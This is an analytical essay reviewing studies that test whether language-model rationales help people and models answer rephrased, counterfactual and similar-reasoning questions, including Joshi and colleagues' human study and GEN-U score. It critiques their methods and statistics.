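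Unlike the Kremlin counterfactual, this one changes the facts. A rationale about Vulcan doesn't help with a question about Neptune, so Paul and colleagues had a model write separate reasoning for each version. They then paired questions from one version with reasoning from the other and measured how far accuracy fell. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their own reasoning.

| What they changed | Question | Reasoning | Fall in ChatGPT's accuracy | Fall in GPT-4's accuracy |
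|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only (the "indirect effect") | Vulcan | Neptune | 15.3 points | 40.0 points |
| Question only (the "direct effect") | Neptune | Vulcan | 9.1 points | 22.2 points |

GPT-4 answered 93.5% of the unaltered questions correctly. If it had always followed the reasoning, swapping the reasoning would have made nearly all of those answers wrong. Accuracy fell by 40 points, so GPT-4 changed between 40% and 53% of its answers, assuming it always answered yes or no. The upper figure assumes that the 6.5% of answers that were wrong at first all became right.

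Paul and colleagues also state that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. This figure matches the average of its indirect effects on three tasks (40.0 on StrategyQA, 21.0 on mathematics problems and 29.1 on questions about cause and effect). They conclude that language models do not reliably use their reasoning steps.

However, it makes sense for a model to ignore reasoning about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan. Paul and colleagues saw something like this in mathematics, where GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and continued with correct ones. A small indirect effect could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use written reasoning, or that it detects a problem with the altered reasoning and rejects it.

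One of their examples is closer to the 95-acre Kremlin example. The question is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. In the original facts, the bird can travel at least 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km, so the answer is yes. The altered rationale is that the bird couldn't manage the flight if the distance were more than 15,000 km. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed their answers to no, but Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, still answered yes. Paul and colleagues mark Llama's answer as a failure, but it's reasonable because the altered rationale only describes what would happen if the cities were further apart and doesn't change the actual distance.

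Changing only the question is more like Joshi and colleagues' test, since the model sees a new question with the original reasoning. Paul and colleagues interpret a large fall in accuracy here as a sign that the model gives more weight to the question than to the reasoning. That interpretation makes sense only if they kept scoring against the original answer, so that a model loses marks when it responds to the new question. If so, GPT-4 usually gave the original answer even after the question changed. That looks like copying, but the reasoning didn't cover the new question, as a gold rationale in Joshi and colleagues' test does.

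### When answers change with the wording

A language model may answer a rephrased or counterfactual question incorrectly because of the wording, even if the rationale is sound. Faghih and colleagues measured how often this happens with paraphrases. They tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and set each model to always output its most probable next word so that differences between its answers would come from the wording, not chance.

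OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions in one factual dataset correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across several wordings of each question. But the two results differed for 13.9% of the questions. The changes cancelled out in the average because some answers became right and others became wrong. Not every change was between right and wrong, since the researchers counted declining to answer as a separate result. Across all the models and datasets, this mismatch reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones.

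Negation causes problems even for more recent models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negative to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time. Across the eight models tested, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

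These rates probably overstate the problem for yes/no counterfactuals. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might assume the "not" was a mistake. The Kremlin counterfactual is an ordinary question with no negative word.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used questions much more like the Kremlin pair. They asked 15 leading models and one that had only been pretrained both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", along with similar comparisons of dates and places. They used 4,834 pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as inconsistent only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

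By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 13.49% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% when it reasoned at modest length before answering. The stronger reasoning models of 2025 therefore rarely contradicted themselves systematically, though this standard excludes occasional slips.

In one case, Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. A reader who understood that explanation would expect a yes when the question was reversed to ask whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example for the reversed question, it explained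 that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares negating a question with "incorrect" and with "not correct". A question that begins "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree, so a model might answer yes to a counterfactual worded this way even when the correct answer is no.

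A wrong answer to a negated question doesn't show that the model failed to process the negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open models often get such questions wrong even though some of their components handle the negation correctly. Other components, later in the computation, favour simple shortcuts, and accuracy improved greatly when the researchers disabled them.

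Suppose a model acting as the reader follows every rationale correctly but repeats the original answer on 20% of counterfactuals because of their wording. Flawless rationales would then score 100% on rephrases and 80% on counterfactuals, and some would appear to have failed to convey the relation behind the answer. An evaluator can check for this by asking the same counterfactual in several ways, such as "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" and "Is the Moscow Kremlin unable to fit inside Disney Land?" If the model gets only the second wrong, the problem is more likely to be the wording than the rationale.

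Errors of this kind shouldn't count against a rationale in a test of its usefulness, but they are harder to excuse in a test of whether an explanation predicts the behavior of the model that wrote it, as with Gemini's answers about the Ajay River.

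## Similar-reasoning questions

A similar-reasoning question tests whether the reader learned something from the rationale that applies beyond the original question, such as a fact or a way of working out an answer. The two questions may have the same answer or different ones, so a reader can't reliably answer the new question by copying or reversing the original answer.

That reader can still beat chance if most of the answers are yes. Copying may also help a little, because a yes to the original question often requires several facts to be true, and a question about any one of them then also has the answer yes. Suppose half the original answers are yes, and the similar-reasoning answer is yes for 90% of those questions and 60% of the rest. Copying would score 65%, and always saying yes would score 75%. In the six demonstrations that Joshi and colleagues gave GPT-3, the facts support a yes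 to every original question and every printed new answer is "True", so copying would match all six.

### Swapping an entity or reusing a step

Joshi and colleagues allow two forms of similar-reasoning question. An entity swap applies the same reasoning to a different person, place or thing. A one-step question uses only one step of the original reasoning. For example, one original question is whether an Islamic empire possessed the Land of Israel in the 16th century. The facts are that the Ottoman Empire controlled it and that the empire's religion was Sunni Islam. The one-step question is whether the Ottoman Empire was once Islamic, which needs only the second fact.

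One-step questions are therefore easier than the original, while entity swaps can be harder because the reader needs facts about the new entity.

The study's main example is harder to classify. The original question is "Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health?", and the rationale contains three facts:

1. Oranges are rich in vitamin C.
2. Oranges are very acidic and can wear down tooth enamel.
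3. Too much vitamin C can cause nausea and diarrhoea.

The new question, "Can oranges be bad for health?", covers only one step of the original argument. It resembles an entity swap because "oranges" replaces "vitamin C rich fruits", but the rationale already covers oranges. The second fact is enough to answer the new question, provided the reader accepts that damaged teeth count as bad health, while the original question also required the first fact.

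"Can kiwi fruit be bad for health?" (a made-up example) would be a true entity swap. The rationale suggests two ways to reach a yes, but the reader has to fill in the gaps:

| Reason for answering yes | What the rationale supplies | What the reader must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Acid | Acidic fruit can wear down enamel | Kiwi fruit is acidic enough to do this |
| Vitamin C | Too much causes nausea and diarrhoea | Kiwi fruit is rich in vitamin C, and a person could eat enough of it to have too much |

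A reader could also answer yes without either reason, since almost any food can be bad for someone who eats enough of it. Asking about another fruit wouldn't help. "Could eating cucumbers give someone too much vitamin C?" is a better test because the answer is no, but the reader has to know that cucumbers contain very little vitamin C.

### How unrelated are the questions?

Joshi and colleagues describe similar-reasoning questions as "not related to the original question", but their prompt tells GPT-3 to write "a similar question". Their demonstrations fit the prompt better than the description. These are five of the six, slightly shortened (the sixth is the faulty Yeti question):

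| Original question | Similar-reasoning question | Facts that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is November a bad time to photograph a plum tree in bloom? | Will a plum tree's leaves fall in the autumn? | Plum trees are deciduous, and deciduous trees shed their leaves in autumn |
| Was San Antonio the site of a major battle in the 19th century? | Was the Alamo the site of a major battle in the 19th century? | The Alamo was the site of a major battle in 1836 |
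| Did Isaac's father almost commit a similar crime to Marvin Gay Sr.? | Did Isaac's father almost commit filicide? | Filicide is killing a son or daughter, and God commanded Abraham to sacrifice Isaac before an angel spared him |
| Was the Land of Israel in possession of an Islamic empire in the 16th century? | Was the Ottoman Empire Islamic once? | The empire's religion was Sunni Islam |
| Will silicon wedding rings outsell bromine ones? | Are silicon wedding rings shiny? | Silicon has a natural lustre |

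The new questions only ask about things already mentioned in the original question or its facts. The Alamo replaces San Antonio, but the facts already mention the Alamo. Perhaps "not related" only means that the original answer doesn't determine the new one. If it means that the new question must introduce a new subject, none of the examples does so.

The validation procedure also favours questions that stay close to the original, because workers checked whether a reader could answer each one from the gold rationale. This check would probably exclude the kiwi question but keep the one about oranges, whose answer is nearly stated in the rationale.

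The workers used the gold rationale for this check, but in the experiments people also answered the questions using rationales written by three models. A question can be answerable from the gold rationale but not from a model's. For example, one original question asks whether a baby has ever had a moustache, and a model's rationale was that babies are born without facial hair. People using that rationale got "Has a baby ever had lanugo?" wrong. Lanugo is the fine hair that covers some newborns, and the model's rationale doesn't mention it. If the workers did the check properly, the gold rationale must have covered lanugo.

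That model's rationale was poor, but the same could happen with a good one. A model could justify its answer about vitamin C by explaining that grapefruit interferes with some medicines. This is a sound reason, but the reader learns nothing from it about oranges. A wrong answer to the oranges question would show only that the model used a different argument from the gold rationale. This may partly explain why people did better on similar-reasoning questions with useful gold rationales than with useful model-written ones, although the gold rationales were also more accurate.

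### Reading, facts and methods

A correct answer to a similar-reasoning question can show that the reader understood what the rationale states, applied one of its facts to a new case, or applied its method to one. Chen and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. It answered no and explained that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. The table shows three new questions based on this explanation. The first two are made up, and the third is from Chen and colleagues.

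| What the question tests | Question | What the explanation supplies | What the reader must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Do humans live for more than 70 years on average? | The human lifespan | Nothing |
| Transfer of a fact | Would a human outlive a dog on average? | The human lifespan | The dog's lifespan |
| Transfer of a method | Can turtles outlive sharks? | The idea of comparing lifespans | Both lifespans |

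Most of Joshi and colleagues' published examples test reading comprehension, sometimes by asking the reader to combine two statements. A correct answer is some evidence that the reader used more than the original answer. For instance, no one could learn that the Ottoman Empire was Islamic from a bare "yes" about the Land of Israel. But a correct answer isn't evidence that the reader could apply the reasoning to a new case.

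The explanation may not help the reader much with the turtle question, even though the question requires applying the method to a new case. Anyone who knows what "outlive" means already knows to compare lifespans. A wrong answer would more likely come from not knowing how long the animals live.

A similar-reasoning question is a better test of an explanation if readers are likely to start with the wrong method. One of the worked examples in Chen and colleagues' prompts explains that a pear floats because it is less dense than water. Someone who thought that heavy things sink could learn from this that floating depends on density. A new question could be: "A log weighs two tonnes and has a density of 0.7 grams per cubic centimetre. Would it sink in water?" A reader who goes by weight will probably say yes, while one who has learned to compare densities and knows the density of water will say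 no.

### Too near and too far

If a new question is too similar to the original, the reader can answer it by remembering the rationale. If it is too different, the answer depends on what else the reader knows.

Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether the turtle question was too far away. Some thought they could predict the model's answer from the explanation, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't mention how long turtles or sharks live. Knowing some biology might not help much either, because the answer depends on which species of shark the reader has in mind. Greenland sharks can live for more than 250 years, but many other sharks live for only a few decades.

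To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only if it followed from the original question, the model's answer and its explanation. Annotators could fill gaps with common sense. For example, if the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators can predict that the model will say pigs can use them, because pigs are omnivores. But if the explanation is that omnivores can eat meat, annotators can't predict what the model will say about pigs and chopsticks, so that question doesn't count.

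The examples in their prompts show roughly when they thought a reader could infer a model's answer from its explanation. In one, a model claims that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so couldn't easily defeat a 20-pound macaque. The reader should predict that the model will also say an elephant can't defeat a tiger, because the elephant's supposed weight still applies, even though the explanation doesn't give a tiger's weight. In another, a model claims that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. The reader should make no prediction about palm trees, because the claim about citrus trees doesn't carry over to them. By this standard, the turtle question probably shouldn't count, unless the lifespans of turtles and sharks are common sense.

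Even with this rule, annotators agreed only moderately on StrategyQA, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. They judged that between 53% and 59% of the questions written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a mixture of the two could be answered from the explanation, although the prompt had asked for questions whose answers could be guessed confidently. For Polyjuice, an older program that edits the original question without using the explanation, the figure was 56%. Using the explanation made the questions much more varied but hardly any more likely to be answerable from it.

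#### The weight of a dollar bill

In another example from Chen and colleagues' prompts, the model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a single pea on a scale. The model says no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill on a scale. The suggested prediction is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

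Mayne and colleagues object that this prediction requires knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. If that estimate is 3 grams, the model will answer no, and the prediction will be wrong even though the answer is consistent with the explanation. They argue that the question mainly tests whether the model's general knowledge matches the predictor's.

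Chen and colleagues recognise this problem but tell annotators to fill in anything missing from the explanation with human knowledge, because checking what the model believes for every question would be slow and difficult. An evaluator could ask the model what a dollar bill weighs and discard the question if the answer is unexpected. This would catch some cases, but the model might give one weight when asked directly and rely on another when making the comparison.

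The right answer to the pea question also depends on how it is scored. Most real peas weigh well under half a gram, so the factually correct answer is no. But a reader trying to predict the model's answer should accept the rationale's figure of 1 gram per pea and answer yes. When a question is far enough from the original to need outside facts, a reader can therefore be marked wrong for believing the rationale or for doubting it, depending on the answer key.

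#### Supplying the missing facts

A question can test a method without testing outside knowledge by including the new facts, as the log example does. The setup in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* may have a similar benefit, since the original and new questions share a background passage, which may contain the facts the reader needs.

But supplying facts can make the explanation less necessary. For one set of questions, Hong and Roth added one or two of StrategyQA's supporting facts to the original question. The stronger of their two predictor models then predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly before seeing any explanation. This was its highest score on any type of question, and it left less room for the explanation to help. It is better to supply only the facts about the new case and let the reader get the method from the explanation.

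Mayne and colleagues avoid distant questions by choosing near neighbours from real data. They also warn against making the change too small, because a test that changes only one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact.

### How far a rationale reaches

How far is too far also depends on the rationale. "All birds can fly" applies to many more new questions than "eagles can fly".

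Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its own outputs on two tasks, summarising news articles and answering medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. The model also wrote new inputs to which each explanation should apply. An explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" fits nearly any news story, whereas a medical explanation might apply only to patients with a runny nose, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting more than three months. Human annotators checked each new input against its explanation and found that the explanation applied fully to 74 of 76 news articles but only 52 of 90 medical questions.

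Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that tests of this sort may work better for tasks that depend on skill than for tasks that depend on knowledge. That is plausible, but their instructions contributed to the difference, because they told the model to explain its summaries in abstract terms and to base its medical explanations on details of the patient's case. The model also made far more mistakes when it divided the medical explanations into separate points for the annotators to check. Medical knowledge may be unusually hard to test, but the results are better evidence that general explanations apply to more cases.

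The type of explanation can also affect which new cases people apply it to. Joshi and colleagues cite Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, as evidence that human rationales help people generalise better to unknown circumstances. The experiments used invented plants, animals and objects. For example, participants read that a plant called a narp has a speckled pattern, that a gene called XP2 causes the pattern, and that the pattern attracts butterflies, which help with pollination. They then read about two other speckled plants:

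| Plant | Cause of the speckles | Function of the speckles |
|---|---|---|
| Narp | XP2 gene | Attracting butterflies |
| Toma | XP2 gene | Camouflage |
| Lak | YZL gene | Attracting butterflies |

Participants learned another fact about the narp's pattern, such as that it was very dense, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely this was to be true of tomas and laks as well.

In the first experiment, 252 people explained in their own words why narps, or one of the other invented things, had the feature. Those who mentioned its function rated the case with the same function, such as laks, about 0.9 points higher. Mentioning the cause had no significant effect on ratings for the case with the same cause. People who already thought function was important might have both given functional explanations and rated laks higher, so this result alone doesn't show that the explanations influenced the ratings.

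In the second experiment, with 484 people, Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied the explanations themselves. Everyone read about both the cause and the function, and then a final sentence stated that narps have speckles either because of the gene or to attract butterflies. The average rating for cases with the same function was 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after causal ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to ratings for cases with the same cause.

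The difference of 0.38 points is small, but it came from emphasising one reason over another when everyone had the same facts, so two rationales containing the same information could lead readers to different conclusions about a new case. But the experiments can't show that explanations help people generalise *better*, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, because there is no correct answer to whether an invented plant has a dense pattern, and no group went without an explanation for comparison.

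A set of similar-reasoning questions that included only cases like tomas could miss the effect of the butterfly explanation, because the explanation mainly changed what people expected of cases like laks.

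## Whether rationales help people and models answer correctly

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues tested whether model-written rationales helped people answer correctly. Fewer than one in five of the rationales corrected people's answers, and about a third left people with the wrong answer. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so these figures are out of date. But the study also tried all three kinds of probe question on human readers, and the results show how easy it is to read too much into such a test.

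### The 2023 study of human readers

The rationales came from three models that each answered StrategyQA questions and gave a reason. GPT-3 had six examples in its prompt. The other two were versions of T5, Google's open model. Joshi and colleagues trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) on their whole training set and T5-3B (3 billion parameters) on only 128 examples.

Five crowd workers answered each question, read one model's rationale, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer at each stage and classed each rationale as useful (wrong before, right afterwards), not useful (wrong afterwards) or unsure (right both times). The last column of the table is the sum of the useful and unsure shares, which is the percentage of questions that readers got right after reading the rationale.

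| Source of rationales | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Readers right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.04% | 20.30% | 25.76% | 53.93% | 74.2% |
| T5-3B | 56.70% | 18.12% | 35.15% | 46.72% | 64.8% |
| T5-Large | 67.03% | 15.06% | 44.10% | 40.82% | 55.9% |
| All three | | 17.83% | 35.00% | 47.16% | 65.0% |

T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but wrote the least useful rationales. Readers' accuracy (last column) was 14 points higher than GPT-3's own and 11 points lower than T5-Large's, so they weren't simply adopting each model's answer. Writing quality may explain some of this, since a separate group of workers found more factual errors in the T5 models' rationales, and more irrelevant and repetitive material in T5-Large's.

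Joshi and colleagues describe the "not useful" rationales as misleading, but the category also includes rationales that failed to change a wrong answer. One of their two examples asks whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins (the rapper Ja Rule, with whom he has a long-running feud). The rationale calls Atkins "a good friend", which could easily mislead a reader who had correctly answered no. The other example asks whether the gods Apollo and Baldur have similar interests, and the correct answer is yes. The rationale explains that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur the god of light and peace. This reasonably supports a yes, but it may not have persuaded readers who had started with no.

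Because the category mixes these cases, it's impossible to tell from the published shares whether rationales helped overall. After seeing the rationales, readers answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Before, they could have answered as few as 47% correctly, if no rationale misled anyone, or as many as 82%, if every "not useful" rationale did. The rationales could therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 18 points or lowered it by as much as 17. Joshi and colleagues released the answers from both stages, so anyone can calculate the actual effect.

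The table does allow a rough comparison between models. Readers of GPT-3's rationales must have been right at least 54% of the time before seeing them, since that is the "unsure" share. If readers of T5-Large's rationales started at the same level, those rationales raised their accuracy by at most 2 points and may well have lowered it.

Taking the majority answer also hides some changes and exaggerates others. A rationale counts as useful if the number of workers with the right answer rises from two to three, but as "not useful" if it rises from none to two, and as "unsure" if it rises from three to five.

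People may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the rationale. If readers guessed at random both times, 25% of rationales would count as useful, 50% as not useful and 25% as unsure. Real readers don't guess afresh each time, but some will reconsider when asked the same question twice. A control group that read an irrelevant text between the two answers would show how often this happens.

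The rationales made readers agree with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with GPT-3's rationales, to 0.30 with T5-3B's and to 0.24 with T5-Large's. But a persuasive false rationale can also make readers agree, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They classed 15.26% of the rationales as useful, 54.88% as not useful and 29.85% as unsure.

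### Looking for the features of a useful rationale

Joshi and colleagues also asked workers to check StrategyQA rationales for eight properties, such as being factually valid, being concise, adding new information, and leaking the answer. They used a statistical model to estimate how each property affected the chance that readers would answer correctly. No property made much difference by itself. Correct grammar combined with leakage raised the estimate more than any other pair, which makes sense, since readers who can see the answer don't need to reason. But the increase was 0.226 on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 0.55, so it could easily be chance.

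The best complete combination had every property except coherence and a clear association with the model's answer. Its log odds of 0.139 correspond to a probability of about 53%.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the main results. For single properties, the log odds range from −0.714 to −0.540, which would mean that readers were right after about 33% to 37% of rationales, but the actual figure was 65%. Since 35% is the share of rationales that were "not useful", the researchers may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the properties that appear to help would be the ones that hurt. The workers also agreed poorly about the properties, with an average alpha between 0.17 and 0.27, so the analysis is weak evidence either way.

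### Do useful rationales help with new questions?

In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues had people use the rationale for an original StrategyQA question to answer its probe questions. Five workers again answered each item, and this time the rationales included the gold ones. The researchers concluded that useful rationales help people generalise to new questions, while those that aren't useful often mislead them.

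| Probe question | Author of the rationale | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Models | 72.31% | 24.31% | 90.52% |
| Rephrase | People (gold) | 94.68% | 34.24% | 94.35% |
| Counterfactual | Models | 68.20% | 39.26% | 55.03% |
| Counterfactual | People (gold) | 79.50% | 57.34% | 71.83% |
| Similar-reasoning | Models | 45.69% | 38.54% | 71.77% |
| Similar-reasoning | People (gold) | 74.38% | 54.34% | 90.27% |

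These numbers must be accuracies, although the appendix introduces them as differences in accuracy before and after people read the rationale. The table is headed "Generalization Accuracy", and every number in it is positive, whereas the discussion of the paper's chart of differences mentions negative bars for rationales that weren't useful. The discussion also states that "unsure" rationales did worse than useful ones on similar-reasoning questions, but in the table they do much better, at 71.77% against 45.69%. Both can be true if people already knew many of the answers in the "unsure" group and so had less room to improve.

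The accuracies also appear to have been measured after people read the rationale. A rationale counts as useful only if people first got the original question wrong, so they are unlikely to have got 72% of the rewordings of that question right before reading the rationale.

#### A partly circular result

The large gaps for rephrases and counterfactuals follow partly from how the researchers defined the categories. By definition, people get the original question right after reading a useful rationale and wrong after reading one that isn't useful. If they are consistent, they will give the same answer to a rephrase and the opposite answer to a counterfactual, so they will get both right if they got the original right and both wrong if they didn't.

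| Category | Original question, after reading | Rephrase, if consistent | Counterfactual, if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Right | Right | Right |
| Not useful | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unsure | Right | Right | Right |

Consistency alone would therefore produce a 100-point gap between useful and not useful rationales on both kinds of question. The actual gaps for model-written rationales were 48 points on rephrases and 29 on counterfactuals. These gaps show that people's answers to related questions tend to be consistent, but they aren't separate evidence that the rationales taught people anything.

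The problem remains even though the chart measures the change in accuracy. People in the "useful" group first got the original question wrong, so they probably got many of its rewordings wrong too and had plenty of room to improve. The "not useful" group includes everyone who was right at first and then misled, so some of its scores were bound to fall.

It is also unclear whether people had already read the rationale when they gave their "before" answers. According to the main text, they answered the probe question without the rationale and then again with it. But the questionnaire in the appendix put the original question and its rationale first, so people would have read the rationale before first answering the probe.

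The "unsure" results on counterfactuals are more informative. In these cases, people answered the original question correctly both before and after reading the rationale. They got 90.52% of the rephrases right but only 55.03% of the counterfactuals, barely better than guessing. Some people were probably repeating their original answer, though incorrect labels and confusing wording would also lower the score.

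#### The similar-reasoning questions

A similar-reasoning question is a fairer test because its answer doesn't follow from the original answer. On these questions, the accuracy gap between useful and not useful model-written rationales shrinks to about 7 points. Even with useful rationales, people got only 45.69% right, less than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

The source of the rationale made a big difference:

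| Author of the rationale | Useful | Not useful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (gold) | 74.38% | 54.34% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-3 | 51.63% | 36.61% | 15.0 points |
| T5-3B | 41.93% | 36.77% | 5.2 points |
| T5-Large | 43.61% | 42.11% | 1.5 points |

The claim that useful rationales help with new questions therefore has some support when people or GPT-3 wrote the rationales, but very little when the T5 models did. Even the larger gaps are uncertain, because the paper doesn't give margins of error or the number of questions in each group. The groups also contain different questions, and if some topics are harder for people to follow, they will do badly on both the original question and its similar-reasoning questions whatever the rationale contains.

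One of the study's examples shows that a rationale can help people answer correctly while giving them a false belief. The original question is whether the lead singer of Nine Inch Nails is associated with the film director David Lynch. According to the rationale, the singer is Trent Reznor, who was a producer for Lynch's 1985 film "Split". With this rationale, people correctly answered yes to both the original question and "Is Trent Reznor associated with David Lynch?" But Lynch made no such film. Reznor's real connections to him include producing the soundtrack for *Lost Highway* (1997).

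A better experiment would randomly give some people the rationale and others either nothing or only the original answer, then compare their scores on all the probe questions. Researchers would then not need to sort the rationales by how people did on the original question.

### Replacing people with models: GEN-U

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Joshi and colleagues designed an automatic score called GEN-U. It uses two small models as readers, both versions of T5-base that the researchers trained on StrategyQA. One answers the probe questions without a rationale, and the other answers them with the rationale for the original question. Each probe question gets a score:

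- **−1** if the reader with the rationale is wrong
- **0** if both readers are right
- **1** if the reader with the rationale is right and the other is wrong

GEN-U is the most frequent of these scores. The scores match the categories for human readers, with 1 for useful, 0 for unsure and −1 for not useful.

Here is a made-up example for the rationale that gives the areas of the Moscow Kremlin (68 acres) and Disney Land (85 acres):

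| Probe question | Correct answer | Reader without rationale | Reader with rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Disney Land large enough to hold the Moscow Kremlin? | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Would the Moscow Kremlin fit within Disney Land's grounds? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land? | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Does Disney Land cover less than 50 acres? | No | No | Yes | −1 |
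| Does the Moscow Kremlin cover more than 60 acres? | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

GEN-U is the most frequent score, which is 1. The average would be 0.4 because it also counts the one failure and the one question that needed no help.

If the reader with the rationale had also got the third question wrong, the scores would be 1, 0, −1, −1 and 1, a tie between the best and worst possible results. With five questions, two scores always tie for most common unless one appears at least three times. Joshi and colleagues don't explain how they broke ties.

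The score also depends on the mix of questions. If three of the five are rephrases, a rationale that only revealed the answer could earn a 1 even if the reader failed the other two. Nor does a score of 1 mean that reading the rationale changed any one reader's answer, because GEN-U compares two separately trained models, which may have learned different things in training.

#### How closely GEN-U tracks human results

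Joshi and colleagues compared three measures by how strongly they were associated with human utility:

| Measure | Association with human utility | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-U | 0.227 | Theil's U |
| Whether the model answered the original question correctly | 0.035 | Theil's U |
| Similarity to the gold rationale (BERTScore) | 0.041 | Correlation ratio |

Theil's U measures how much uncertainty about one variable disappears when you know another:

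U = (uncertainty at first − uncertainty that remains) ÷ uncertainty at first

The measure is 0 if knowing the score doesn't help at all and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. If the researchers calculated it for predicting utility, knowing a rationale's GEN-U score removes about 23% of the uncertainty about whether people found the rationale useful, found it not useful or were unsure. Knowing whether the model was right removes only 3.5%. GEN-U is clearly the better predictor, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the association is still low.

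The BERTScore figure isn't comparable with the other two. BERTScore uses a language model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, on a continuous scale. The correlation ratio measures how far the average score differs between the three categories, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that the categories account for. Here the ratio is 0.041, so that share is less than 0.2%. Similarity to the gold rationale therefore had almost no relationship with usefulness, but the figures don't show that GEN-U is between five and six times as good.

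Neither statistic shows whether a score rises or falls as rationales get better. A score that was consistently high for bad rationales and low for good ones would have the same Theil's U as one that did the opposite.

#### Using GEN-U as a reward

Joshi and colleagues then used GEN-U to train T5-Large to write more useful rationales. They used Quark, a method that Ximing Lu and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes several rationales for each training question, and the researchers score them and group them by score. They put its group's tag in front of each example and continue training, so the model learns what kind of rationale goes with each tag. Afterwards, they use the best group's tag to ask for a good rationale. A penalty during training limits how far the model drifts from how it wrote before.

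The researchers repeated the human test on the retrained model:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Unsure | 40.82% | 42.79% |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.03% | 65.06% |
| Average GEN-U | −0.315 | −0.26 |

The human results improved slightly. On 458 test questions, about 9 more rationales were useful and 18 fewer were not useful, while the model got about 9 more questions wrong. Two independent samples of this size would typically differ by chance by about 2.4 percentage points in the useful share and 3.3 in the not useful share. Using the same questions both times makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Joshi and colleagues give no margins of error, so the improvement may be due to chance.

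They also don't report whether the retrained model gave away its answers more often. Such leakage can raise scores on both GEN-U and the human test, so a small gain on both doesn't show that the reasoning in the rationales improved.

### Passing reasoning from one model to another

More recent studies have used much stronger models as readers. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. Large reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers replaced the reader's chain of thought with one from another model and let the reader finish from there.

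The researchers used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. Another 100 came from a benchmark where the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must work out the instruction that connects them. To reduce leakage, they had OpenAI's o4-mini model remove any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning.

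They compared four conditions:

- no reasoning at all
- the reader's own reasoning
- reasoning from one other model
- reasoning that several models wrote together

In the last condition, some models proposed short candidate sentences, and a different model picked the one to which it assigned the highest probability. The models repeated this until the reasoning was complete.

Pal and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency, which is how often two readers gave the same answer. On MedCalc-Bench, sharing the same reasoning increased consistency from 25% to as much as 66%. On the instruction task, consistency rose from 54% to 62%.

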